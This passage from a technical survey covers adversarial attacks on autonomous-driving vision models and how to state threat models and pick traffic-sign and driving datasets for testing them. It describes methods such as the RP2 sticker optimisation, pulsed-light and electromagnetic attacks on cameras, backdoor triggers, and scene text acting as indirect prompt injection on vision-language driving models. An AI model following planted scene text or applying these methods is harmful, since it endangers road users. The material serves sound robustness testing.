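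Some attackers don't target a particular object. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the attacker's stated goal is to degrade perception as a whole, and the attacker may manipulate the camera or the radar but not both at once. A fall in mAP is a reasonable measure for that goal, but a poor one for an attack meant to hide one pedestrian, because a detector can miss that pedestrian while its average over thousands of objects hardly changes.

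### Points of access

He et al. sort physical attacks by whether the attacker changes the scene, shines light during the attack or alters the camera. This choice also determines which cars are affected, since an altered sign can mislead every car that passes it, whereas an altered lens affects one car wherever it goes.

| Point of access | What changes in the image | What the attacker needs | Datasets that can represent it |
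|---|---|---|---|
| Image file | Any pixel value | Access to the software between camera and model | Any suitable labelled images |
| Sign surface | Pixels on the sign | Brief access to the sign | Sign crops, or full scenes that show the sign's outline |
| Road surface | An area of road that grows as the car approaches | Access to the lane | Driving videos with the camera's height and angle |
| Lens | A fixed area of every frame, or streaks near bright lights | Time alone with the car | Driving scenes; streaks also need suitable lights in the scene |
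| Light on or at a sign | The sign's colour or brightness | Line of sight to the sign, or a device mounted on it | Sign photographs combined with recordings of the light |
| Pulsed light at the camera | Brightness and contrast | Line of sight to the camera, usually in dim surroundings | Sets of separate exposures, which ordinary collections lack |
| Electromagnetic interference | Often coloured strips across the frame | A device close to the camera | Driving scenes with simulated strips |
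| Text in the scene | Readable words | A place to display them | Driving images with questions and answers, such as DriveLM |

A dataset most faithfully simulates attackers who can access the image file, because the tester edits the same kind of file as they would. Testing attacks on signs and roads requires more information about the scene. Besides the dirt-like patches that mislead lane models, Gupta and Passerone describe road posters that make 3D detectors detect objects that don't exist. A patch or poster pasted flat onto a photograph would have the wrong perspective, so the tester needs to know the camera's position and angle relative to the road.

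The attacker in He and colleagues' study needs time alone with the car, for example while it is parked or at a garage. The scratch stays in place, but it produces a streak only when a bright light hits it, such as another car's headlights. A daytime photograph without a strong reflection can't represent this attack, even if it shows a suitable vehicle. The translucent film that Zolfi and colleagues tested is easier to simulate because it covers the same part of every frame.

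Kühr and colleagues used a rotating display of infrared lights, mounted at a traffic sign. People can't see infrared light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it as red, purple or magenta. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but must know whether the car's camera has such a filter. The attack also needs long exposures, which limits it to dawn or night for typical cameras. Ordinary photographs of signs don't show how a given camera would record the infrared pattern, so the researchers first photographed the display and overlaid those photographs on an image of a sign to find the best position. They then tested the real display at distances of up to 20 metres.

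#### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

Many cameras take several exposures of a scene, short ones for the bright areas and long ones for the dark areas, and merge them into a single high dynamic range (HDR) image. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, aimed pulsed light at cameras to make these exposures inconsistent. In their notation, the attacked image is

$$I = \mathcal{H}(\{X_b + Q_b\}_{b=1}^{n})$$

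where X_b is what exposure b would have recorded without the attack, Q_b is the light added to it, and 𝓗 is the camera's merging process. If the pulses add much more light to some exposures than to others, the merged image may come out too bright, too dark or low in contrast.

Most image datasets contain only the merged image, and nobody can recover the separate exposures from it. A tester could darken photographs from BDD, but wouldn't know whether any real pulse of light could produce that darkening. Domeke and colleagues therefore used simulated scenes and recordings from eight cameras. Their attacker needs a line of sight to the camera, but doesn't need access to it or knowledge of the merging algorithm or the driving model.

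The effect of pulsed light depends heavily on ambient light. With the same simulated light source in the same place, the output darkened by 54.6% at night but brightened by only 2.4% by day. A threat model that includes pulsed light without limiting it to night would greatly exaggerate the danger.

The researchers also tested a parked car running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with a light three metres in front of the camera. In 23% of the frames, the area showing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. The areas showing a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter. The display showed neither the planned path nor the blocked-path marking that had appeared without the attack. This is a system-level effect on the display, but Domeke and colleagues don't claim that object detection or vehicle control failed. HDR merging is not the only possible cause of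 darkening in their tests, because 27% to 30% of frames from a camera without HDR also darkened severely.

#### Electromagnetic interference

A camera sends its image to the computer row by row. Electromagnetic interference can cause some of this data to go missing, and the software then assigns the wrong colours to the affected rows, leaving coloured strips across the picture. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (AAAI 2025), Liao, Yan and colleagues simulated these strips on 10,000 images from BDD. They cite earlier work showing that a device the size of a credit card, placed close to the camera, can carry out the attack while the car is operating.

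They assigned the images at random to four groups: no attack, mild (1 to 6 strips), moderate (7 to 12) and severe (13 to 20). On daytime images, the object detection mAP of one model, A-YOLOM, was 0.829 without an attack and 0.727, 0.513 and 0.327 under the mild, moderate and severe attacks. The same model also marks the area where the car can drive, and its mean IoU for this task fell only from 0.907 to 0.782 under the severe attack. Object detection was therefore much more sensitive to the strips than road segmentation.

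To check the simulation, Liao and colleagues used 100 photographs that another team had rephotographed under real interference at three strengths. They simulated the same number of strips in the same positions and measured the fall in mAP across a range of detectors. The fall showed no statistically significant difference between real and simulated strips. That is encouraging, but a test on a limited number of detectors can miss a moderate difference. The comparison also doesn't show that an attacker can choose where the strips appear, because they copied the positions from real attacks.

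The attacker's control over the image depends partly on the sensor. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports that earlier attacks on CCD sensors, which are common in scientific and industrial cameras, could control individual pixels and insert arbitrary patterns. An attacker with this control could attempt an appearing attack, for example by adding a false white car. Attacks on CMOS sensors, which Kühr and colleagues describe as typical in autonomous vehicles, can change colours, including that of a traffic light. Researchers who assume control over individual pixels must therefore state which sensor makes this possible.

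#### Text that a model can read

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in words. If a driving system uses one, text on a sign or a wall may influence the model's answer as a user's instruction would. The OECD's summary of NIST's taxonomy lists this manipulation under generative models as "indirect prompt injection". *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) also includes prompt attacks among the threats to a model in use.

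An attacker who uses written words needs somewhere to display them and may not need to optimise any pixels. The attack changes the model's answers to questions, so a dataset that contains only boxes around objects can't show the effect. The tester needs driving images with questions and reference answers, and the attacker's text has to remain legible at the resolution the model receives.

### Limits on the change

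For digital attacks, papers usually limit the perturbation δ with a norm, a single number for its size. Three norms are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } \delta_i \neq 0$$

The L∞ norm, used for the earlier budget of 8/255, is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm combines the sizes of all the changes, and the L0 norm counts the changed values, however large the changes are. The same number allows very different changes under different norms. On a 32 × 32 colour crop with 3,072 values, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the crop would change each value by only about 2.3/255, but the attacker could instead make larger changes to a few values.

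None of these budgets suits a sticker. A patch of 9 × 9 pixels has 243 colour values, and each can change by the full range from 0 to 1. The change can therefore have an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of √243, or about 15.6. These norms are very large by the standards of digital attacks, even though the patch covers less than a tenth of the crop. The practical limits on a sticker are its physical size, its position, and the colours a printer can produce.

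*REAP* (2022), a benchmark for patch attacks on signs, specifies patch sizes in inches in one of its versions. It groups the signs in street photographs from Mapillary Vistas by shape and approximate standard size, so that pixels can be converted to inches. The paper argues that a size in inches is more informative about the threat than a pixel count.

Take a stop sign that measures 36 inches between opposite sides. The area of a regular octagon of width w is

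$$A = 2(\sqrt{2}-1)\,w^2 \approx 0.828\,w^2$$

which comes to about 1,074 square inches. A 10 × 10 inch patch covers 100 square inches, or 9.3% of the sign. If the sign is 32 pixels wide in the image and the camera faces it directly, one pixel corresponds to 1.125 inches. The patch is then 8.9 pixels wide and covers about 79 pixels. In a frame of 1,280 × 720 pixels, that is less than 0.01% of the image.

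| Width of the sign in the image | Width of the patch | Pixels covered by the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 4.4 pixels | 20 |
| 32 pixels | 8.9 pixels | 79 |
| 64 pixels | 17.8 pixels | 316 |
| 128 pixels | 35.6 pixels | 1,264 |

The patch covers 9.3% of the sign in every row, but the model receives 64 times as many patch pixels in the last row as in the first. If the attacker designs the patch as a 100 × 100 pixel picture, each image pixel on the 32-pixel-wide sign covers about 127 pixels of the design, so most fine detail averages out. A threat model should therefore give the patch size in inches or centimetres and the range of sign widths in pixels.

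Fixing the patch size in pixels causes a different problem, because the sticker's physical size then depends on how many pixels wide the sign is in the image. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels on a sign 32 pixels wide would measure 22.5 inches on each side and cover 47% of the real sign. On a sign 128 pixels wide, it would measure only 5.6 inches on each side.

Whether people notice an attack depends on more than its size. Chi and colleagues rate patches as cheap but highly visible. Visibility may not stop an attacker, though, because people may take an altered object for decoration, street art or vandalism, as Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and become active in a car's headlights at night. Researchers who call an attack "stealthy" should therefore specify who is looking, from what distance and at what time of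 day. The claim remains their opinion unless they test it on people.

### One perturbation for one image or for many

A per-instance attack computes a new perturbation for each image. A per-class attack uses one perturbation for all images of a class, such as all stop signs, and a universal attack uses one for every image. With the same set S of allowed changes, the per-instance attack is always at least as strong:

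$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta_i \in S} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i) \;\geq\; \max_{\delta \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

On the left, the attacker chooses the best δ for each image, while on the right the attacker must use one δ on all n images. Suppose patch A fools the model on one photograph of a sign but not on another, and patch B does the reverse. A per-instance attacker uses each patch where it works and succeeds on both photographs. If no other patch does better, an attacker who must use the same patch on both succeeds on only one. A per-class attack falls between the two because it needs to work on only one class, not all classes.

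The inequality applies to the best possible perturbations under the same limit, and published figures rarely allow that comparison. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list success rates of 90–99% for PGD and 80–92% for universal perturbations. These rates fit the expected order, but they come from different studies, and the PGD attacks had an L∞ limit of 0.03 while the universal attacks had an L2 limit of 0.3. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much an attacker loses by using one perturbation on every image.

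On a road, a per-instance attack is close to impossible without access to the image file. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 60 metres before a sign in about 4.3 seconds. At 30 frames per second, its camera takes about 130 images in that time, each from a slightly different position. The attacker would have to compute a perturbation for each image and insert it before the model processes that image.

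A sticker can't change from frame to frame, so even one made for a single sign has to work across many images of it. He et al. dealt with this by averaging the effect of one scratch over a sequence of frames where the target vehicles appeared in roughly the same part of the image. The effect carried over to new scenes and vehicles viewed from a similar position, so the scratch is more general than a per-instance attack but not universal.

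*REAP* gives the attacker some signs of each class and keeps the rest for testing, which provides the separate test images that a per-class or universal perturbation needs. A per-instance result, like a white-box result, is still useful as an upper bound on attack success. If a model withstands a strong per-instance attack within a given patch area, one fixed patch of that size is unlikely to do better.

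### Attacks on the training data

In NIST's terms, all the attacks described so far are evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker manipulates the training data or the training process, which changes the trained model's parameters. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger, such as a small yellow square, appears in the image.

A backdoor trigger and an adversarial patch can look the same in a photograph, but the attacks happen at different stages. An evasion attacker searches for a pattern that fools a trained model, while a backdoor attacker alters the training data so that the model learns to respond to a pattern the attacker chose. To test a backdoor, the tester must retrain the model on altered data and state how many training images the attacker can change. This number doesn't apply to evasion attacks, which don't change the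 training data.

Evasion and poisoning can overlap if a manufacturer collects images from its cars for further training. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that a physical attack may also act as poisoning while a system is still learning. An altered sign could fool a car today and, if someone labels its photograph wrongly, influence the next version of the model. Researchers studying evasion should therefore state that the victim model's training was complete before the attack and that the attacker had no influence on it.

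### A complete threat-model statement

Suppose a team wants to test whether a sticker could hide stop signs from a detector whose developer keeps the model secret. The team trains its own victim model and attacks it as an outsider would. Its threat model could read as follows.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Victim | A detector that finds and names traffic signs in single camera frames. The team trained it on MTSD. |
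| Stage | The model is in use. The attacker had no influence on its training. |
| Goal | Hiding. The attack succeeds if no box of any class with a confidence of at least 0.5 overlaps the real stop sign with an IoU of at least 0.5. If the detector finds the sign but misnames it, the attack has failed. |
| Eligible cases | Stop signs that the victim detects and names correctly both without a patch and with a plain grey patch of the same size in the same place. |
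| Knowledge | The attacker doesn't know the architecture, weights, training data or preprocessing. The victim has no added defence. The attacker receives no answers and makes no queries. |
| Surrogate | A detector with a different architecture, trained on MS-COCO. |
| Point of access | The front of the sign, once, before the car arrives. The attacker can't touch the car, its camera or its image files. |
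| Limit on the change | One flat, printed square of 10 × 10 inches below the word "STOP", in printable colours. The team assumes that every sign is 36 inches wide, so the patch covers 9.3% of it. |
| Visibility | Passers-by may see the patch. The study makes no claim that it is inconspicuous. |
| Scope of the perturbation | Per-class: one pattern for all stop signs. |
| Conditions | Daylight, no rain or snow, signs between 32 and 128 pixels wide, and viewing angles of up to 30 degrees. |
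| Images | The attacker computes the patch on stop signs from BDD. The team tests it on LISA, using one frame for each physical sign. |
| Type of result | Digital and model-level. The team adds the patch to photographs with software and doesn't test printing, tracking across frames, map data or braking. |

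## Choosing a traffic-sign dataset

The dataset determines which signs a test covers, whether the model has to find a sign or only classify it, and how many separate signs the success rate is based on. Much of the research on attacks uses GTSRB or LISA, both more than a decade old. Neither suits every question, and researchers often modify them before use in ways that affect the results.

### Eight datasets compared

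Some datasets contain crops, in which one sign fills most of the picture. These crops are suitable for testing a classifier. Testing a hiding attack requires full scenes, because the attack succeeds when a detector fails to find the sign in the scene.

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes GTSRB, whose images come from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads. The figures for LISA come from UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* page, and those for its later extension come from *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2015). *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2016) introduces Tsinghua-Tencent 100K (TT100K), made from street-view panoramas of five Chinese cities. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues,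 2019) introduces MTSD, built from photographs that users of the Mapillary platform took around the world.

GTSDB is the detection counterpart of GTSRB. Its number of images and categories come from the Institut für Neuroinformatik's page *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, its classes from Ertler and colleagues, and the rest from Møgelmose and colleagues. The figures for Belgium's BelgiumTS are second-hand, and those for China's CTSRD describe a public copy, Baselight's *Chinese Traffic Signs*. *ARTS* (ALmutairy, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2021) presented a collection of American signs. The University of Vermont's *Automotive Repository of Traffic Signs* page offers the collection in three versions (Easy, Challenging and Video-Logs) but gives no counts, so its class count below comes from *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

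| Dataset | Country | Images | Sign instances | Classes | Resolution in pixels | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 51,840 | Over 1,700 physical signs, 30 images of each | 43 | Signs from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 | Crops |
| GTSDB | Germany | 900 | 1,206 | 43, grouped into 3 categories for the competition | 1,360 × 800 | Full scenes |
| BelgiumTS, classification | Belgium | About 9,000 | 8,851 | 62 or 108 | 11 × 10 to 562 × 438 | Crops |
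| BelgiumTS, detection | Belgium | About 9,000 | 4,627 or 13,444 | 4 categories | 1,628 × 1,236 | Full scenes |
| LISA, original | USA | 6,610 | 7,855 | 47 | 640 × 480 to 1,024 × 522 | Full scenes, often cropped by users |
| LISA, extension | USA | 5,638 | 6,094 | 35 | 1,280 × 960 | Full scenes and video |
| TT100K | China | 100,000, of which 10,000 show signs | 30,000 | 221, of which 45 are common | 2,048 × 2,048 | Full scenes |
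| MTSD | Worldwide | 52,453 fully and 47,547 partly labelled | 257,543 in the fully labelled images | 313 | About 1 to over 16 megapixels | Full scenes |
| ARTS | USA | No official count | No official count | 175 | No official figure | Full scenes |
| CTSRD, public copy | China | 5,998 | 5,998 | 58 | Varies | Crops |

Published comparisons often give other numbers, usually because they count something else. For LISA, the 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues lists 6,000 images, which is the number of frames rounded down, while other papers count its 7,855 signs. With the extension, the dataset has almost twice as many of each (12,248 frames and 13,949 signs) but is still called LISA.

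GTSDB's official page lists three categories, the table by Møgelmose and colleagues lists four, and the table by Ertler and colleagues lists 43 classes. Ertler and colleagues count only 852 signs in GTSDB because they leave out labels that are not public. For BelgiumTS, they give 108 classes, while the 2023 survey gives 62. In the detection part of BelgiumTS, Møgelmose and colleagues count 4,627 annotations, but *Review. Machine learning techniques for traffic sign detection* (2017) reports 13,444 annotations of 4,565 physical signs. A tester who uses BelgiumTS should count the classes and labels in the downloaded files.

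The survey dates MTSD to 2017, but Mapillary (2019) announced it in June 2019. The earlier date probably belongs to Mapillary Vistas, another dataset from the same company, which labels the fronts and backs of signs but not their meaning.

The totals for the largest datasets need careful reading. Nine-tenths of TT100K's images show no signs. In MTSD, only 82,724 of the 257,543 boxes have one of the 313 class labels. Annotators marked another 85,122 signs as impossible to classify, for example because they were too small or too blurred. Mapillary keeps the labels of MTSD's 10,544 test images private, so outsiders have to measure an attack on the 5,320 validation images or set aside part of the training data.

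### How LISA and GTSRB became the standard

A survey by Pavlitska and colleagues lists 19 studies of attacks on traffic-sign models. Thirteen use GTSRB, five use LISA and three use TT100K. Four of the five LISA studies also use GTSRB. The pairing goes back to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), for which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues trained one classifier on each dataset. They published both models with their attack.

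#### The sticker attack

The attack, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), is white-box and targeted. It computes one perturbation for a particular sign and tries to make it work from many distances and angles. In simplified notation, it solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\left[J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)\right]$$

M is the mask for the stickers. J is the classifier's loss for the attacker's chosen label y\*, so lowering J moves the output closer to that label. The images xᵢ include real photographs of the sign and artificially altered ones, and Tᵢ rotates and rescales the perturbation to match the sign in each image. NPS is the non-printability score. λ sets how strongly the attack penalises large changes.

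Eykholt and colleagues found that the position of the stickers mattered, and they used the optimisation to choose it. They first let the perturbation cover the whole sign but penalised its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the change in a few places. They then used a mask to limit the perturbation to those places and ran the attack again with an L2 penalty. They printed the final design, a set of black and white rectangles, then cut the rectangles out and stuck them on a real stop sign. They also tried stickers shaped like graffiti, and posters that covered a whole sign with a subtly altered picture of it.

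#### Two classifiers and their stop signs

LISA-CNN is a small network with three convolutional layers. Eykholt and colleagues trained it on the 17 most common of LISA's 47 classes, and it classified 91% of the test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN is a larger network, based on a public implementation of a design that had done well in the GTSRB competition. Its accuracy was 95.7%.

GTSRB-CNN's dataset combines German signs with American stop signs. The team had no German stop sign for its physical tests, so it replaced every stop sign in GTSRB's training, validation and test images with ones from LISA. According to Møgelmose and colleagues, the American stop sign is identical to the one in the Vienna Convention, the treaty that most European signs follow. The swap therefore changed the camera and the surroundings more than the sign. But because the stop signs were all photographed with different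 cameras from the other signs, the classifier could have learned to identify them by camera differences. It recognised 99.4% of 181 stop-sign photographs that the team took itself, which suggests that it had learned more than the look of LISA's cameras.

A later paper that trains the same network on the original GTSRB is testing a different model, even if it calls it GTSRB-CNN.

#### Laboratory and drive-by results

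For the laboratory test, the team photographed each altered sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, they filmed the approach from about 250 feet with a smartphone on a car moving at up to 20 mph, then classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if both classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label.

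| Attack | Victim | Chosen wrong label | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Poster with an altered arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 | No test |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 | No test |
| Black and white rectangles on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
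| Black and white rectangles on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN recognised the unaltered signs in every laboratory photograph and every sampled video frame, so ordinary errors don't explain these results. But the samples are small, and one photograph more or less changes a laboratory rate by almost seven points. At a steady 20 mph and 30 frames per second, one approach would give about 26 sampled frames, and the team filmed two approaches for each GTSRB-CNN result. The drive-by percentages therefore probably come from dozens of pictures of one sign in one place.

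Some of the laboratory attacks also succeeded only by a small margin. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN gave the sign with the rectangles a score of 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop". The graffiti stickers failed only at close range, four times at 5 feet and once at 10 feet.

The most important limitation is that neither classifier had to find the sign. The researchers cropped each picture by hand to match the images they had used to compute the attack. When they used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the targeted success rate of the rectangles fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label in 90% of cases, and GTSRB-CNN in 100%. A real detector rarely draws its box exactly where a person would, so the rates with random crops are more realistic.

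#### A habit that continues

GTSRB was already practical before this study because it came from a public competition, has an official test set and is small enough to train on quickly. Zhu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 99.67% for the best classifiers, so almost every test image can be used to test an attack. After 2017, researchers could also download the two victim models and compare a new attack directly with RP2.

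Later groups reused each other's data and code. For *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner took their version of LISA and their code for both networks from Zhong's group, which had attacked signs with shadows in 2022. Pavlitska and colleagues criticise the field for repeating the same two models and show that other networks can react very differently to the same attack.

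Work outside attack research still uses the same two datasets, LISA and GTSRB. *Smaller is Better* (2025), on making vehicle models smaller and easier to explain, tests its method on both and calls them widely used. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* introduces a new dataset, TS-1M, with a benchmark and a field experiment. Recent attacks on whole scenes, such as those with electromagnetic interference or a scratched lens, use driving datasets instead of traffic-sign datasets.

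### Dropped classes and resized crops

Two papers that use LISA may have tested on different sign classes. The original dataset has 1,821 images of stop signs but only two of the "Speed Limit 55" sign, according to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019). Two images are too few for a network to learn a class, so most researchers drop rare classes. Eykholt and colleagues kept 17 classes, while Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) used a version with 16 classes and 6,834 images. If those images all come from the original dataset, the other 31 classes together had about 1,000 images, or 13% of the total.

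Dropping rare classes makes the classifier's task easier. Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) report 99.71% accuracy for LISA-CNN, compared with 91% for Eykholt and colleagues. The architecture is the same, but the classes, the split and the training settings differ, and nobody has measured how much each contributes to the gap. The 2024 test set is a fifth of 6,834 images, or about 1,367, so 99.71% means four errors. The eight networks in the 2024 comparison made between two and ten errors each, and differences this small are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

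The choice of classes also limits which errors an attack can cause. With 16 classes instead of all 47, a sign can get only 15 wrong labels instead of 46, and a targeted attack can't make the classifier label a stop sign as one of the removed classes. A car on the road will still encounter the removed signs, and a 16-class classifier has to give each of them one of its 16 labels.

Some researchers merge classes instead. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* combined LISA with GTSRB and put yellow American signs into a single class. Merging classes could change an attack's success rate. LISA-CNN mislabelled all 15 laboratory photographs of the right-turn poster, 11 as "Stop", one as "Yield" and three as "Added Lane". "Added Lane" and the right-turn sign are both warning signs. If all warning signs formed one class, those three answers would count as correct, and the same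 attack's untargeted success rate would fall from 100% to 80%.

Most sign classifiers take images of 32 × 32 pixels. Shrinking a GTSRB sign 222 pixels wide to that size removes about 98% of its pixels. LISA's smallest signs measure 6 × 6 pixels, so resizing stretches 36 pixels over 1,024. An attack with ε = 8/255 on the resized image can change all 1,024 independently, which gives the attacker more control than changing the original 36 would. To represent someone who alters the sign or the camera's image file, the tester has to apply the perturbation before resizing.

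Resizing can also distort shapes. Møgelmose and colleagues put the width of American speed-limit signs at about 0.8 of their height, so resizing them to a square makes them a quarter too wide. GTSRB's images also include a margin of about 10% around the sign. If a tester trains a model on images with the margin and attacks crops without it, some errors may come from the change in framing, as they did with Eykholt's random crops.

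Some of LISA's original frames are greyscale. A coloured patch on one of these frames would be the only colour in the image, which no camera would produce. The tester should convert the patch to grey or exclude those frames.

A detector's accuracy depends on the size of the whole scene image. Ertler and colleagues ran one detector on MTSD with images up to 4,000 pixels on the longer side and again with a limit of 2,048. At the lower limit, average precision fell from 87.3 to 80.2 overall and from 73.0 to 52.3 for signs smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. If a tester shrinks the scenes to save computing time, the detector will miss many small signs even without an attack. Counting those signs as eligible cases will make a hiding attack seem more successful than it is.

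### Thirty images of one sign

GTSRB's 51,840 images show about 1,700 physical signs. As a car passes a sign, its camera records a sequence of images, which Stallkamp and colleagues call a track. They discarded tracks with fewer than 30 images and classes with fewer than nine tracks, then took 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. Without this sampling, signs that cars pass slowly, such as stop signs, would have added many nearly identical images to the dataset.

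The images in a track still resemble each other, with the same scratches, the same background and mostly the same light. Stallkamp and colleagues therefore assigned whole tracks to either the training or the test set to keep the two sets statistically independent. They had seen the problem in earlier work, where one classifier reached 95.5% on about 36,000 images of Spanish signs. Those images had been split at random, with only the classes balanced, so nobody could tell whether the same signs were in both sets.

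A random split by image would put almost every GTSRB sign on both sides. If each image has an 80% chance of going into the training set, the probability that a track of 30 ends up divided is

$$1 - 0.8^{30} - 0.2^{30} \approx 0.999$$

On average, 24 pictures of each sign go into the training set and six into the test set. The classifier is tested on signs it has already seen, so its clean accuracy will probably be too high.

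A classifier trained on near-copies of the test images may be more confident about them and harder to fool, so an attack looks weaker than it would on new signs. A universal patch can instead look stronger if the attacker computed it on other pictures of the same signs. A careful test therefore needs three separate groups of physical signs: one to train the classifier, one to compute the patch and one to count successes.

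#### Reading a split from its numbers

Readers can often tell which split a paper used from the number of images. Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) report 51,839 GTSRB images, one fewer than the original paper, split 75.64% to 24.36%. The official test set has 12,630 images, or 24.36% of that total. Hardly anyone would choose such a ratio by hand, so the paper almost certainly used the official split.

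Suppose another paper reports 31,367 training images and 7,842 test images. This is an 80/20 split of 39,209 images, the size of the official training set alone. If every track had been kept whole, the number of images in each set would be a multiple of 30, or one less for the set containing the track with a missing image. Dividing the two totals by 30 leaves remainders of 17 and 12, so at least one sign must have pictures in both sets.

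That alone doesn't prove that leakage affected the paper's results. The authors may have used the 7,842 images only to choose training settings and then measured the attack on the official test set. A reader also can't tell from the totals how many tracks the split divided. A reader needs the code or a clear description to find out whether the program shuffled single images or whole tracks. If it shuffled single images and the success rate was measured on the 7,842 images, nearly every sign in the test was also in the training data.

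#### How many signs a result rests on

Even the official test set is less informative than its size suggests, because its 12,630 images show only 421 physical signs, with a track of 30 images for each. If an attack succeeds on 80% of 12,630 independent images, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.7 points. If the attack tends to succeed or fail on all 30 images of a sign together, the margin is closer to ±3.8 points, as it would be for 421 independent images. The rarest classes have as few as nine tracks in the whole dataset and about two in the test set, so a success rate reported for 60 images of such a class may describe only two signs.

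Testers can't easily correct for this on the official test images, because Stallkamp and colleagues shuffled them and removed the track information to prevent cheating in the competition. The training images are still grouped by track, according to Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page, so a tester who wants a result per sign can hold out whole tracks from the training set.

#### The other datasets

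The original LISA has annotations on every fifth video frame, so neighbouring images often show the same sign. It has no official test set, so each group makes its own. Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) report an 80/20 split for LISA but don't state whether they kept all images of the same sign on one side of the split. If they didn't, that may be one reason for the 99.71%. The LISA extension has a separate test set, with annotations on every frame.

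TT100K's panoramas were taken about 10 metres apart. Ertler and colleagues list its signs as unique, but Zhu and colleagues say the same sign can appear in successive pictures, and that its appearance varies more than in GTSRB because the viewpoint changes more. A tester should group the pictures by location before making a new split.

MTSD has the cleanest separation of signs. Ertler and colleagues chose fully labelled images taken far apart, so that each box belongs to a different sign. The partly labelled images show signs from the training set again, from nearby positions. They can help train a victim model, but a tester shouldn't count attack successes on them if the victim or the patch was trained on the training set.

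### Matching the dataset to the question

GTSRB with its official split is the best choice for comparing a new classifier attack with published ones. A tester who needs LISA for this comparison should use the same class list and split as the published paper, and report the number of images in each class. Testing a classifier on either dataset will not show whether the attack works on a detector.

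Testing a hiding attack on a detector requires full scenes with many sign types. MTSD offers the widest range of countries, cameras and weather, and its unique signs suit a universal patch. Its annotators marked signs that are partly covered or cut off by the edge of the picture, so a tester can exclude them. GTSDB is too small for most purposes, with 300 evaluation images of up to six signs each.

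TT100K is useful when a sign's exact outline matters, because it provides a pixel mask of each sign as well as a box. With the mask, software can keep a patch on the sign's surface and behind any branch that covers it. The *REAP* benchmark applies patches to signs in Mapillary Vistas in a similar way. TT100K's 90,000 scenes without signs also suit appearing attacks, since any sign the detector reports there should be a false alarm. However, Ertler and colleagues point out that TT100K labels only standard round and triangular signs, so a correct detection of another kind can be counted as false.

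Tests for American roads need American data because, as Møgelmose and colleagues found, American signs other than the stop sign have little in common with those of the Vienna Convention. Many are white rectangles with text, where a European sign would have a coloured border and a symbol. The LISA extension includes video, so it suits tests of attacks that must keep working throughout a vehicle's approach to a sign. Both parts of LISA come from sunny southern California, and its makers advise researchers interested in bad weather to use other datasets. ARTS has more classes than LISA, and *Object Tracking and Geo-localization from Street Images* (2021) released a second version of it. That paper warns that sign designs vary between states and that billboards, hand-made signs and number plates can fool a detector even without an attack.

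A transfer attack with separate data requires two datasets that share some classes. GTSRB and BelgiumTS are a natural pair for European signs. Zhu and colleagues note that Chinese signs also follow international patterns, so TT100K or CTSRD can supply speed-limit signs for training a surrogate when the victim was trained on GTSRB. The stop sign is the safest match between LISA and the European datasets. The modified GTSRB of Eykholt and colleagues is unsuitable for pairing with LISA because its stop signs come from LISA.

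## Choosing a driving-scene dataset

Traffic-sign datasets have no labels for the edge of the road, the distance to the next car or the angle of the steering wheel. To attack a model that computes one of these, a tester needs a dataset that has the matching labels and was recorded with cameras arranged much like those on the vehicle in the threat model.

### Labels and cameras

The table lists the commonly used datasets. The figures for Udacity's steering data come from Deng and colleagues, and those for DriveLM come from *SimpleLLM4AD* (2024), which presents a driving model trained on DriveLM.

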